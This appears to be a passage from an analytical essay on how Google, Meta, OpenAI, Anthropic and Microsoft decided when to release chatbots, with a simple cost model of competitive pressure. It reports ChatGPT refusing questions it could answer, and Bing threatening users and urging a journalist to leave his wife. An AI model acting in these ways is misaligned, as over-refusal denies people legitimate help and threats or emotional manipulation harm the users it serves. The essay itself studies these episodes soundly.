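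Screenshots of BlenderBot 3's replies appeared within days of its release. Input's *Meta stands by its occasionally racist chatbot* reported that it had told a Wall Street Journal reporter that Donald Trump "will always be" president. Meta kept the chatbot's website open, whereas Microsoft had withdrawn Tay in less than a day. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, wrote that it was "painful" to see some of the replies but that public demonstrations were important for building better systems. Fortune (2022) observed that the kind of output that had led Microsoft to withdraw Tay now counted as a necessary part of training, and thought this was fair enough.

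Pineau added that users had flagged only 0.11 per cent of replies as inappropriate. That is about 290 of the 260,000 messages that received feedback. Judges had found 45 per cent of the original BlenderBot's replies unacceptable, but the two figures are hard to compare because the judges were reading replies to deliberate attacks. The newer figure also depends on users to complain, and only a quarter of them gave feedback. Users who believe a conspiracy theory are unlikely to report a chatbot for agreeing with it.

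### GPT-3 and Project December

OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, and offered the model through an API from June 2020. Developers had to apply for access and have OpenAI review their products before releasing them to the public. OpenAI said it would cut off anyone who used the model for purposes such as harassment, spam or deliberate deception. At first, developers could not fine-tune the model through the API, according to Solaiman.

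Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, used GPT-3 to run the website Project December. For a few dollars, visitors could talk to a chatbot or make their own by writing a short description of a character and an example of how it spoke. In July 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle's *The Jessica Simulation* described how Joshua Barbeau had used the site and some old messages from his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, to imitate her about eight years after her death. He knew he was talking to a program and found comfort in it.

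The article brought Rohrer many new visitors, and he approached OpenAI because he needed to use GPT-3 more. According to The Register, OpenAI said he would have to stop visitors from making their own chatbots, filter out sensitive subjects, and monitor conversations for misuse. Rohrer refused, partly because he thought people's conversations with the chatbots were intensely private. OpenAI ended his access within two months of the Chronicle's article.

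Barbeau's conversations would have passed most of the tests in this field. The program's replies were not abusive, and nobody deceived him about what it was. But OpenAI still had reasons to worry. Pereira had never agreed to be imitated, and a stalker could have used the same form to imitate a woman who had left him. OpenAI also could not tell in advance which grieving users would find comfort in such a chatbot and which would find it hard to stop using it.

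OpenAI's demand for monitoring also shows a drawback of offering a model through an API instead of publishing its weights. The company can stop misuse only if it or the developer looks at what people write, and people write things to a chatbot imitating a dead fiancée that they would not want a moderator to read. If Rohrer had been running a downloaded model, nobody could have made him choose between his users' privacy and his website. After OpenAI ended its part in Project December, he kept the site going with other language models.

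### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations, saying that it was far better than earlier models at hacking into computer systems. The organizations were given access so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's stated reason was unrelated to human-like language. By then, models had passed for people in Turing tests, and the public used them every day.

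The remedies for human-sounding chatbots do little against this danger. A model that helps someone break into a hospital's network does the same damage even if it is polite and says it is a machine. Delaying release makes more sense for Mythos than it did for GPT-2, because software companies can use the time to fix the flaws Mythos finds. No similar fix could protect the readers GPT-2 might fool.

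It is less clear how much time defenders needed. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. If other developers kept to that trend, Anthropic could expect its restriction to give defenders a lead of months at most.

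Anthropic opened a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The filter that Facebook tested on BlenderBot in 2020 was similar, but it suggested a new topic instead of giving the user a weaker model's answer.

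## Why Google kept Meena and LaMDA inside the company

Google announced Meena in January 2020. It did not publish the weights of Meena or its successor, LaMDA, or open either model to outside developers, whereas Facebook published BlenderBot's weights and OpenAI let approved developers use GPT-3. The public could not try either Google chatbot until August 2022, when Google let small groups of people use LaMDA for three set activities.

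Google gave some reasons at the time, but most of what outsiders know about the arguments inside the company comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation of March 2023, which Fox Business reprinted as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The Journal relied heavily on unnamed current and former employees. ChatGPT was already a great success by then, so anyone who had wanted Google to release a chatbot sooner looked far-sighted and had good reason to talk, while Google had equally good reason to describe its delay as responsible.

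### The AI Principles of June 2018

Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Department of Defense use AI to identify and track possible drone targets. Google dropped the project. On 7 June 2018 Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, announced seven principles for the company's work on AI. 9to5Google (2018) reported that he had discussed them with other leaders, including the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

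Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Several apply to chatbots. Google said it would go ahead with a project if it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. It would try to avoid unfair bias and unintended results that could cause harm. Where appropriate, it would test a system in a "constrained environment" and monitor it after release.

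These standards were less concrete than Google claimed. Google did not explain how to weigh a million pleasant conversations against a hundred racist ones, or how much bias was too much. Two managers could use the principles to justify opposite decisions about a chatbot based on the same test results.

Even with the principles in place, Google released Duplex, which sounded human, after promising that the program would identify itself. But Duplex could handle only a few kinds of phone call, whereas users can lead an open-domain chatbot to any subject.

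### Meena and the refused release

Around the time of the principles, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, which Google owns, began a side project to build a chatbot, which became Meena. When Google announced it, Adiwardana and Luong cited safety and bias as the reasons for not offering a public demonstration. They also wrote that Google was evaluating the risks and benefits of publishing the model's weights, and might do so within months to help other researchers. Two years later, outside researchers who wanted to test Meena still could not get access.

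Few people complained at first that Google had not released Meena. An article in MIT Technology Review said the caution was probably a good thing and reminded readers of Tay. A developer from the chatbot company Rasa, writing in VentureBeat, hoped Google would publish the model and its data so engineers could make it practical. The developer still expected few companies to let Meena talk to their customers until somebody had dealt with the risks Google had acknowledged.

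Meena's developers wanted to release it at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020. Nemade is a better source than most because he spoke under his own name and co-wrote the Meena paper with Adiwardana and nine others. But he was on the losing side of the argument, and the Journal did not identify the executives who refused or explain which standard Meena had failed.

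A Google spokesman confirmed part of Nemade's account. He told the newspaper that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred it from wider release "for various reasons over the years". Google has not confirmed that the principles were the only reason, or even the main one.

### Timnit Gebru's departure

In December 2020, a dispute at Google became public over "Stochastic Parrots", a paper about language models by Timnit Gebru, Bender and others. Gebru said Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining about this in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough.

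In both accounts the paper was a cause of the quarrel, but they differ on how her job ended and why Google objected to the paper. A company might well reject a paper about its own technology because it was weak, but it might also call a paper weak because it disliked the conclusions. Outsiders could not easily tell which had happened.

Google had withheld Meena 11 months before Gebru left, so her departure can't explain that decision, but it may have made Google more cautious afterwards. Jeff Dean, who led Google's research, tried hard to show that the company still cared about responsible AI, and in May 2021 Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group. People familiar with the company told the Journal that years of such controversies had made executives wary of public demonstrations. That is plausible, because if a Google chatbot had insulted somebody after December 2020, news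 stories would have mentioned the researcher who had warned about language models. But the Journal's sources did not connect her departure to any particular release that Google cancelled.

Google let its researchers publish similar warnings. In January 2022, Thoppilan and colleagues wrote in the LaMDA paper that people might not know they were talking to an artificial system, or might imagine it had a personality, and that someone could exploit this to deceive or manipulate them. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had raised much the same concern a year earlier. Google's managers probably found it easier to accept in a paper that presented LaMDA as a step towards safe and practical chatbots.

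### LaMDA in the Assistant and on stage

Meena's developers gave it more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Noam Shazeer joined them. He had helped invent the Transformer, the design that GPT-3 and many other language models use. From 2020 he and De Freitas looked for ways to put LaMDA into the Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month for tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant's managers experimented with using LaMDA to answer users' questions, but executives would not offer a public demonstration, according to unnamed people familiar with the work.

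An audience of that size makes rare faults common. If each of those 500 million people had asked LaMDA one question a month, and one reply in 10,000 had been offensive, the number of offensive replies would have been

500,000,000 / 10,000 = 50,000 a month.

A start-up with 10,000 users and the same chatbot would have had one.

In May 2021 Google said publicly that it hoped to use LaMDA in the Assistant, Search and its office software, as 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* recalls. Pichai introduced LaMDA that month at Google's annual conference by playing two recorded conversations, one with LaMDA speaking as the dwarf planet Pluto and the other as a paper aeroplane. Researchers had prepared the conversations only days before, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai, according to people briefed on the matter.

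Recordings were safe because the audience could not ask awkward questions. LaMDA's roles, an aeroplane and Pluto, also made it unlikely that anyone would take it for a person. Even so, The Next Web (2021) described its manner as eerily human. As the aeroplane, it called the person it was talking to "my good friend", and as Pluto, it complained that people did not appreciate it enough.

In Google's announcement of LaMDA, two of its vice presidents wrote that the most important question about any Google technology was whether it followed the company's AI Principles. They warned that a language model could absorb bias, copy hateful speech or repeat misleading information, and that people could misuse it even if its training text had been carefully chosen. They did not say how safe LaMDA would have to be before the public could use it.

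### De Freitas and Shazeer leave

By then De Freitas and Shazeer had asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, build it into the Assistant and demonstrate it publicly. People who heard their remarks said the two were frustrated that Google would not release it. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, that November.

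They declined to talk to the Journal, but in an interview posted on YouTube in January 2023, Shazeer said the project had "caused a bit of a stir inside of Google" and that they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". This supports what the unnamed sources said about their motive, though it was probably not their only one, since founders also own a share of what they build. By 2023 they were also competing with Google and had an interest in describing it as slow.

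Character.AI opened to the public in 2022 with chatbots that played Socrates, psychologists and many other characters. It showed that people wanted something like the chatbot Google had not released. Families later sued the company, alleging harm to teenagers. Google's refusal kept this kind of product from the public only briefly, and a small company released it instead, with far fewer people than Google to look for problems and much less money to deal with them.

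### A release dropped and a small one made

Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, the engineer it later dismissed after he said the chatbot was sentient. Lemoine said the company changed its mind when his conclusions began to cause controversy among staff.

He is the only named source for this, and in his account he caused the decision. He also had a grievance against Google. The timing makes his account possible, because people inside the company knew about his views before he went public in June. Google replied that his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its rules, but it did not address whether he caused the decision.

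At the May conference, Pichai announced a very restricted release, an app called the AI Test Kitchen. The Washington Examiner's *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient* quotes him as saying it was meant to give people "a sense of what it might be like to have LaMDA in your hands". Lemoine may have been talking about a broader version that Google had cut back, or he may have misunderstood how far the plans had gone.

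Google began letting people try LaMDA through an app in August 2022. People joined a waiting list, and small groups of Android users in the United States got access first, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*. The app offered three activities. In one, LaMDA described a place the user named. In another, it broke a goal, such as planting a vegetable garden, into smaller tasks. In the third, it chatted with the user, but only about dogs.

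Google (2022) said it had developed ways to keep conversations on topic, because the technology could otherwise produce "endless, free-flowing dialogue". Users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Google said outside feedback was now the most helpful way to improve LaMDA. ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing* reported that Google had already hired people to attack the chatbot, and that they had found further subtle but harmful replies.

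Meta had let people talk to BlenderBot 3 about anything, and the chatbot's offensive replies were soon in the news. Google's restrictions made such publicity much less likely, but they also limited what the company could learn, because a tester allowed to talk only about dogs would not discover how LaMDA answers a question about immigration or suicide.

### What Google's leaders said afterwards

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a Google employee asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity, given that it had had LaMDA for a while. CNBC reported the answers, and several outlets repeated its report. According to Entrepreneur, Dean said Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". Gizmodo reported that he and Pichai worried that a chatbot's mistakes would damage trust in Google's other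 products.

Dean was also worried about accuracy. He said that chatbots met a real need but could make things up when they were unsure, and might tell a user that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. According to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022), Pichai told staff that Google had to be "bold and responsible". The same month, James Manyika, the senior vice president for technology and society, told a conference that these technologies came with "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges". Curry (2022), in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, added that careless releases might lead regulators to step in.

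Pichai returned to the subject in October 2025, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. He credited OpenAI with releasing a chatbot first and said that Google would probably have launched its own a few months later. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes him as saying that Google's chatbot had not yet reached a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product". He said that it still had many problems and that releasing it would have carried "a lot of risk".

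Brin was blunter at Stanford University that December. He said Google had "messed up" by not taking language models seriously enough after publishing the Transformer paper in 2017, and by spending too little on the computing power to make them bigger. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he also says that Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

Pichai and Brin were both speaking years after the event and knew how popular ChatGPT had become. Pichai was defending a decision he had been responsible for, and nobody can check his estimate that Google was only a few months behind. Brin is a founder and director of the company, and his criticism also covered his own record, since he had helped shape the AI Principles. That makes it more believable than the same criticism from a competitor. But he gave it in a few sentences, in answer to a broad question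 about AI, and did not discuss any particular decision about Meena or LaMDA.

### Principle or reputation

There is evidence that Google's leaders acted on principle. Nemade, who disagreed with them, said they cited the AI Principles in private, where doing so could not have impressed the public. Google's researchers also based LaMDA's safety objectives on those principles and paid people to test the chatbot against them, spending much more than the company would have needed to if it had only wanted a respectable excuse.

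However, the principles do not clearly explain Google's decisions. They allowed tests in constrained environments, and a limited release of Meena might have qualified. Google refused such a release in 2020 but ran one with LaMDA in 2022. LaMDA had better safety training, which may account for the change, but Google never published a standard that Meena had failed and LaMDA had met, so outsiders cannot check this explanation.

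The principles also don't seem to rule out access for a few outside researchers. A university group that signed a contract and used the chatbot through an API could have done the public very little harm, and might have found faults that Google had missed. Publishing those faults would have been good for safety but bad for Google's reputation, so the refusal fits a concern about reputation better than it fits the principles. Google might also have worried about leaks or the cost of supporting the researchers.

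Fear of damaging Google's reputation is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Dean gave it in 2022, and Brin gave a very similar one in 2025. Companies usually prefer to say they are protecting the public rather than themselves, so executives who admit to protecting the company are probably telling the truth. But Dean had one reason to exaggerate. His staff were asking why a small company had beaten them, and it was more comfortable to say that Google had more to lose than to say it had been slow.

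Dean told staff that Google wanted products "more prominently featuring the language model". Google already used machine learning behind the scenes to interpret searches, but it was much more reluctant to publish a model's own sentences. A biased model can do harm in search too, for example by misinterpreting queries in a dialect less common in its training data, but users don't see the misinterpretation and so can't post a screenshot of it. Safety alone justifies some of this difference, because a program that only interprets searches cannot insult the user or give dangerous advice.

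Protecting users and protecting Google's reputation often lead to the same decision. If LaMDA had told a teenager how to starve herself, it would have hurt both her and Google. The two motives differ when a fault is embarrassing but harmless, or harmful but hard to notice. Dean's example, the elephant's eggs, was an embarrassing mistake that would injure nobody. This is only a hint that he was thinking about reputation, because he was joking at a staff meeting.

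### Search advertising

Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising. Current and former employees and others told the Journal that executives feared a public demonstration might harm this business and Google's reputation.

A chatbot could have hurt Google's search business in two ways. A bad one might make people trust Google less and search elsewhere, so the damage to its reputation would also reduce its revenue. A good one might hurt Google more, and on this theory Google held LaMDA back because it worked too well. Someone who searches for running shoes sees several advertisements and may click on one. If a chatbot names a suitable pair in two sentences, there is less room for advertisements and less reason to look at them.

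De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that chatbots would transform search, so Google's executives had probably heard the idea. Outsiders took the threat seriously once ChatGPT appeared. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* quotes Brian Nowak, a Morgan Stanley analyst, as saying that people would keep fearing that language models would take market share from Google. But his comment was about investors' fears in December 2022, and it doesn't show why Google's executives turned Meena down in 2020.

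The theory fits Meena badly. Meena could not look anything up, and people enjoyed it for its puns about cows, so nobody would have used it to decide what to buy. LaMDA was a more serious threat because it could consult outside sources, but Google said publicly in 2021 that it wanted to use LaMDA in Search. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, said Google had been holding internal demonstrations of search products with generated answers since early 2022. She thought they would be most useful for questions that have no single right answer.

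A company can build a prototype and still welcome reasons to delay it, so this evidence does not rule out a commercial motive. Google had another commercial reason to move slowly with Search. If Search answered questions with text drawn from other websites, fewer people would visit those sites, and Google was already in long-running disputes with news publishers. Executives said internally that generated answers must not upset website owners, according to a person familiar with the matter. That would explain caution about Search, but not the refusal to let people talk to a chatbot on a separate page.

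No named witness has said that Google withheld a chatbot to protect its advertising. Executives would have been unwise to put that in writing, so the lack of a document proves little. For now, the main evidence for the theory is that Google had a motive.

### A product that was not good enough

Google told the Journal that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that people could safely use every day. Its own research supports this. In the January 2022 LaMDA paper, Thoppilan and colleagues called their way of measuring safety "very early work" and wrote that the paper did not describe the final version of LaMDA.

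"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" reports two small tests of LaMDA in jobs Google might have given it. In the first, it played Mount Everest and taught people about the mountain. Raters judged 65 per cent of its messages helpful, but about 30 per cent of its replies gave facts they could not trace to a known source. In the second, it recommended music. Raters judged 57 per cent of those messages helpful, while about 9 per cent contained no recommendation and about 7 per cent had a broken link. In general conversation, LaMDA sometimes kept promising to answer a question later, tried to end the chat early, or invented details about the user.

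An assistant like that would have annoyed people who asked a smart speaker for a song and got only a charming reply. Cost and speed may have been problems too. The developer from Rasa had doubted that Meena could answer in under five seconds on ordinary hardware, and LaMDA was far larger, though Google had much better hardware than most companies.

Some of the people who worked on LaMDA evidently thought it was good enough to release. The Journal described the technology as more powerful than anything else available, but Google let so few outsiders use it that nobody could make a fair comparison. ChatGPT's success shows that millions of people would accept a chatbot that made things up, but they might not have accepted the same mistakes from Google, whose main business was giving people correct information. Pichai made this point in his remark about what people would have accepted from Google.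 His explanation combines quality and reputation, since how good a product needs to be depends partly on which company releases it.

Character.AI avoided much of this problem by selling entertainment. Someone chatting with a simulated Socrates will forgive an invented fact more readily than someone asking about a medicine. Google could have offered LaMDA as a game, much like its Pluto demonstration. Poor accuracy was therefore a good reason to keep LaMDA out of Search, but a weaker reason to keep it from the public. It was no reason to deny outside researchers access, since they would have wanted to study the mistakes.

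Brin's other complaint, that Google did not take language models seriously enough, may explain why these objections won so often. The AI Principles required a project's benefits to substantially exceed its risks. Google's reviewers could easily list the risks, with Tay as an example, but the benefits were harder to describe in 2020, when Meena was best known for a joke about a cow at Harvard. If executives saw the chatbot as an amusing experiment, even a small risk to the company was enough reason to say no. De Freitas and Shazeer expected it to change how people used computers, so they could think the same faults worth tolerating.

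## How competition weakened the caution

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December, Google's leaders were still telling staff that a chatbot's mistakes could damage the company. Two months later, when more than a million people were using ChatGPT, they announced a chatbot for the public, a day before Microsoft was due to show its own.

### Why a rival's launch can change the decision

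A simple calculation shows how a firm can reverse itself without changing its mind about the risk. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a firm expects to gain B by releasing a chatbot. There is a probability p that the chatbot will cause a scandal, which would cost the firm L. The expected cost of a scandal is pL, so the firm waits while

B < pL

Once a rival has launched something similar, waiting has a cost too, because customers and staff may leave for the rival. Call this cost D. The firm now releases its chatbot if

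B + D > pL

Suppose a firm would gain B = 20 by releasing a chatbot, with a probability p = 0.1 of a scandal that would lose it L = 500. The expected loss from a scandal is 50, which is more than 20, so the firm waits. Then a rival launches, and waiting would lose the firm 40. Releasing is now worth 20 + 40 = 60, which is more than 50, so the firm releases the chatbot even though it is as risky as before.

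After the rival's launch, the highest probability of scandal the firm will accept rises from 4 per cent (20/500) to 12 per cent (60/500).

A start-up has less of a reputation to lose. If L is only 50, its expected loss from a scandal is 5, and it releases from the beginning. Because of that launch, the large firm now expects to lose 40 by waiting but only 30 by releasing (20 − 50). Its managers could therefore choose to release a chatbot even if they sincerely wished that nobody had.

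The calculation leaves out a lot. Better safety training lowers p. If p fell to 0.03, the expected cost would be 15 and the large firm would release even without a rival, so a release does not by itself prove that competition caused it. A rival's launch may also lower L, because another chatbot that makes things up would attract little attention. And L covers only the firm's own losses, not harm to the public that nobody traces back to the firm.

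Months before ChatGPT's release, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) described similar incentives in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argued that developers could predict how much a bigger model would improve on average, which made it look like a safe investment, but could not predict everything it would be able to do or say. Money, scientific interest and prestige would still push companies to release such models "despite high uncertainty". No standards for a safe release existed, so each developer had to set its own.

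### Galactica

Meta released Galactica, a family of language models for scientific work, in mid-November 2022, before it had ChatGPT to compete with. The largest model had 120 billion weights (Meta AI, 2022), and the training text included 48 million scientific papers. Meta advertised that Galactica could summarize research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopaedia articles. Users found that it also produced confident-sounding nonsense, some of it offensive, and Meta took down the public demo on 17 November, after three days (VentureBeat, 2023).

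Ross Taylor, one of the developers, later said that eight people had built the model, far fewer than other companies used. In remarks that Willison (2023) reposted, he said the team was overstretched and had released a base model "without checks". A base model has learned only to predict text, with no further training in how to behave. The team had put four warnings about invented facts on the page. They had hoped to learn what scientists would ask, but journalists asked the model about other things.

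Joelle Pineau of Meta told VentureBeat that people had wrongly treated Galactica, a research project, as a product they could use to write their papers. But Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, had encouraged them. On launch day he tweeted that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything" (MIT Technology Review, quoted in Hasnain, 2022). Pineau also said that Galactica invented facts less often than other models. That may be true, but an invented reference is harder to excuse in something that looks like a scientific paper than in casual conversation.

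Meta withdrew the Galactica demonstration but not the models. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reported that researchers could still request them, and Snoswell and Burgess (2022) pointed out in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that the code remained available to anyone.

Chirag Shah, who studies search engines at the University of Washington, already blamed competition. He told MIT Technology Review that large companies release such systems because they feel they must, "otherwise someone else might". Neither Taylor nor Pineau gave that as a reason, and overwork is enough to explain the missing checks. Galactica better shows how Meta responded to bad publicity when it had little to lose by withdrawing a system. Even then Meta was not consistent, since it had kept BlenderBot 3 online through similar publicity three months earlier.

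### ChatGPT, the "research preview"

OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days after Meta took down the Galactica demonstration. It was free, and OpenAI (2022) called it a "research preview". OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, showed bias, and followed harmful instructions. It asked users to report faults and offered them a chance to win up to $500 in API credits.

OpenAI had also done much more than Meta to shape its chatbot's behaviour. People first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI fine-tuned a model on them. The model then produced several replies to the same message, and people ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to score replies, then adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that would score well. OpenAI credited this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, with "substantial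 reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", though the announcement gave no figures.

In terms of the illustration, p had probably fallen. But the method had side effects. People preferred long answers that looked thorough, so ChatGPT was wordy. Training it to be more careful made it refuse questions it could have answered. ChatGPT also reminded users too often that it was a language model. OpenAI listed this as a fault, although anyone worried about users seeing a mind in the text might have welcomed it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* suggested that OpenAI might have learned from Blake Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA.

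OpenAI had finished training the underlying series of models early in 2022, so better training does not explain the launch date. Four people cited in a Reuters report, carried by Daily Sabah in June 2026, said that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023 with its next model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022 Sam Altman, the chief executive, heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and told staff to build one immediately. One of the four recalled that they suddenly had two weeks to release it.

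These people spoke anonymously, more than three years later, when the two companies were racing to sell shares to the public. Even on their account, OpenAI already had the pieces, and the rumour brought the launch forward by about four months. But if they are right, competition began to work before any competitor had launched. The illustration needs only a small change to allow for this. If a firm thinks there is a probability q that a rival will launch soon, waiting costs it qD on average. With the numbers above, the large firm releases first once

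20 + 40q > 50,

which means once it is more than 75 per cent sure that the rival is coming. A company with less to lose would need less convincing.

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to attract many users. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) reposted. Those who did notice bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. The company had misjudged how many people the chatbot's faults would reach, though the safety staff's surprise does not mean that nobody had tested it.

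Users soon found that ChatGPT, like Galactica, invented facts, yet they kept using it. Its extra training probably helped it fare much better than Galactica. It probably also helped that many people wanted a poem or a polite email, where a made-up fact does little harm. Both systems carried warnings, so those cannot explain the difference.

### Anthropic holds back Claude

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the chatbot was no longer so far ahead of what the public could use.

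The illustration implies that Anthropic would release Claude at once, because the company had about 50 employees and no established business to protect. Anthropic waited instead, apparently because it gave weight to harm to other people, which L leaves out.

Amodei had good reason to tell the story this way, since it makes a company that came second look principled. But Perrigo estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei said in February 2026 that the company had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" because of it, according to NDTV. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. Such signals are more believable than ordinary promises, and Anthropic's losses likewise make its stated motive easier to believe.

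Anthropic's restraint failed as a signal to competitors, though, because they did not know about it. A rumour that Anthropic was developing a chatbot reportedly alarmed Altman. OpenAI would have had less reason to hurry if it had also known that Anthropic did not plan to release it.

Amodei thinks the world "probably" gained a few months. That is about right if the alternative was launching Claude in the summer of 2022, since ChatGPT appeared some three months after he decided against it. But if Anthropic had never built Claude, OpenAI might have kept to its March date, in which case the race would have started about four months later than it did. Some of Anthropic's critics argue more generally that its powerful models add to the competitive pressure it warns about, however carefully it releases them.

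Amodei compared the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. The invented numbers above give a less hopeless case. A large firm that releases first expects to lose 30, while two large firms that both wait lose nothing, so neither is tempted to go first. Both can keep waiting as long as each trusts the other to, but the arrangement breaks down if a start-up gains by launching alone.

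### Google and Meta hurry

Shortly after ChatGPT appeared, Google declared a "code red" and called in its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. Google announced Bard, a chatbot that drew on the work behind LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it often reassessed the conditions for releasing a product, and that because of all the excitement it wanted to give Bard to testers even if the chatbot was not perfect (Fox Business).

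ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may have changed Google's mind in two ways. It gave Google more to lose by waiting, and it showed that people would put up with a chatbot's mistakes, which was a good reason for Google to reconsider its caution. Both happened at once, so we can't tell from Google's change of mind which mattered more.

The timing of Google's Bard announcement is better evidence of competitive pressure. It came the day before Microsoft was due to present its new Bing search engine on 7 February, and the public would not have become more forgiving in a day. Although Google rushed the announcement, it gave Bard to testers before opening a waiting list to the public in March. Sundar Pichai told employees in February that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market but had earned users' trust over time.

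Google's earlier fears about its reputation were reasonable. Its preview of Bard and Microsoft's preview of Bing both contained factual errors, and Search Engine Land wrote that Bard's rushed debut had considerably damaged Google's reputation.

Some of Google's own reviewers objected to launching Bard. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance group, had overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. One employee had written that its answers about scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death. Gennai said she had added further risks to the evaluation and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

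The objection was important because it concerned dangerous advice in serious situations, the failure that researchers had no ready test for in 2021. However, outsiders have not seen the whole evaluation, and a reviewer's job is to find faults. According to a former product manager, Google's leaders cited safety objections in 2020 when they refused even a limited release of Meena. In 2023, they responded to such objections by limiting the release instead of blocking it.

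Meta responded to ChatGPT by moving faster but giving fewer people access. In late January 2023, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reorganized parts of the company around AI and wanted to release something quickly, according to The New York Times (2023). Researchers in Paris had a language model ready, which Meta named LLaMA and offered to 4,000 outside researchers. Meta then received more than 100,000 requests for access.

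Competition sped up the release of LLaMA, but Meta still required people to fill out a form to get it. LeCun blamed this on the reaction to Galactica, when, he said, people "threw vitriol at our face". Within days somebody posted LLaMA on 4chan, the message board whose users had goaded Tay, and Meta could no longer decide who had it.

### Bing: restrict and continue

Microsoft's new Bing used OpenAI's technology to answer questions in conversation. Al-Sibai (2023), in *Last Time Microsoft Released an AI, It Lost Control*, described how Bing listed ethnic slurs, threatened users and behaved erratically in its first week. Bing told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

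Microsoft called Bing a work in progress and kept it running. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. The per-conversation limit made sense because a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so a chatbot that has declared its love becomes likely to do so again. A new conversation starts without the strange messages. The limit could not prevent a bad reply to a first question, and it hindered people who had a long but ordinary problem to discuss.

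In 2016 Microsoft had taken Tay offline within a day. Al-Sibai thought it would have done the same with Bing's chatbot if it had not been so eager to enter the AI market, and that is probably part of the explanation. Tay was an experiment in entertaining young people, so Microsoft lost very little by withdrawing it. Bing's chatbot was an attempt to win customers from Google in search, the business that earned Google most of its money.

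Microsoft moved before Google, though, so it was not responding to a rival's search chatbot. In the illustration, its move reflects a larger B more than a larger D. Bing was also a distant second in search, so Microsoft had less trust to lose there than Google.

The two chatbots also failed differently. Tay posted its abuse publicly on Twitter, about 100 times a minute. Bing replied to one person at a time, and its worst remarks became public only when users shared them. Microsoft could reduce Bing's problem by shortening conversations, but a limit of five messages per person would have done little against a crowd telling Tay to repeat a slur. A careful company with no commercial motive might therefore have kept Bing open but withdrawn Tay. It might also have closed Bing for a week while engineers worked out what had gone wrong, which Microsoft did not do.

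### Excessive caution or overridden warnings

One reading of these months is that firms had been too cautious. ChatGPT made things up from its first day, yet by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Bing's threats embarrassed Microsoft for a few weeks but did not ruin it. If Google had overestimated the damage a scandal would do, it could not have found out without releasing a chatbot. De Freitas and Shazeer, who left Google when it would not release LaMDA, had judged the demand correctly.

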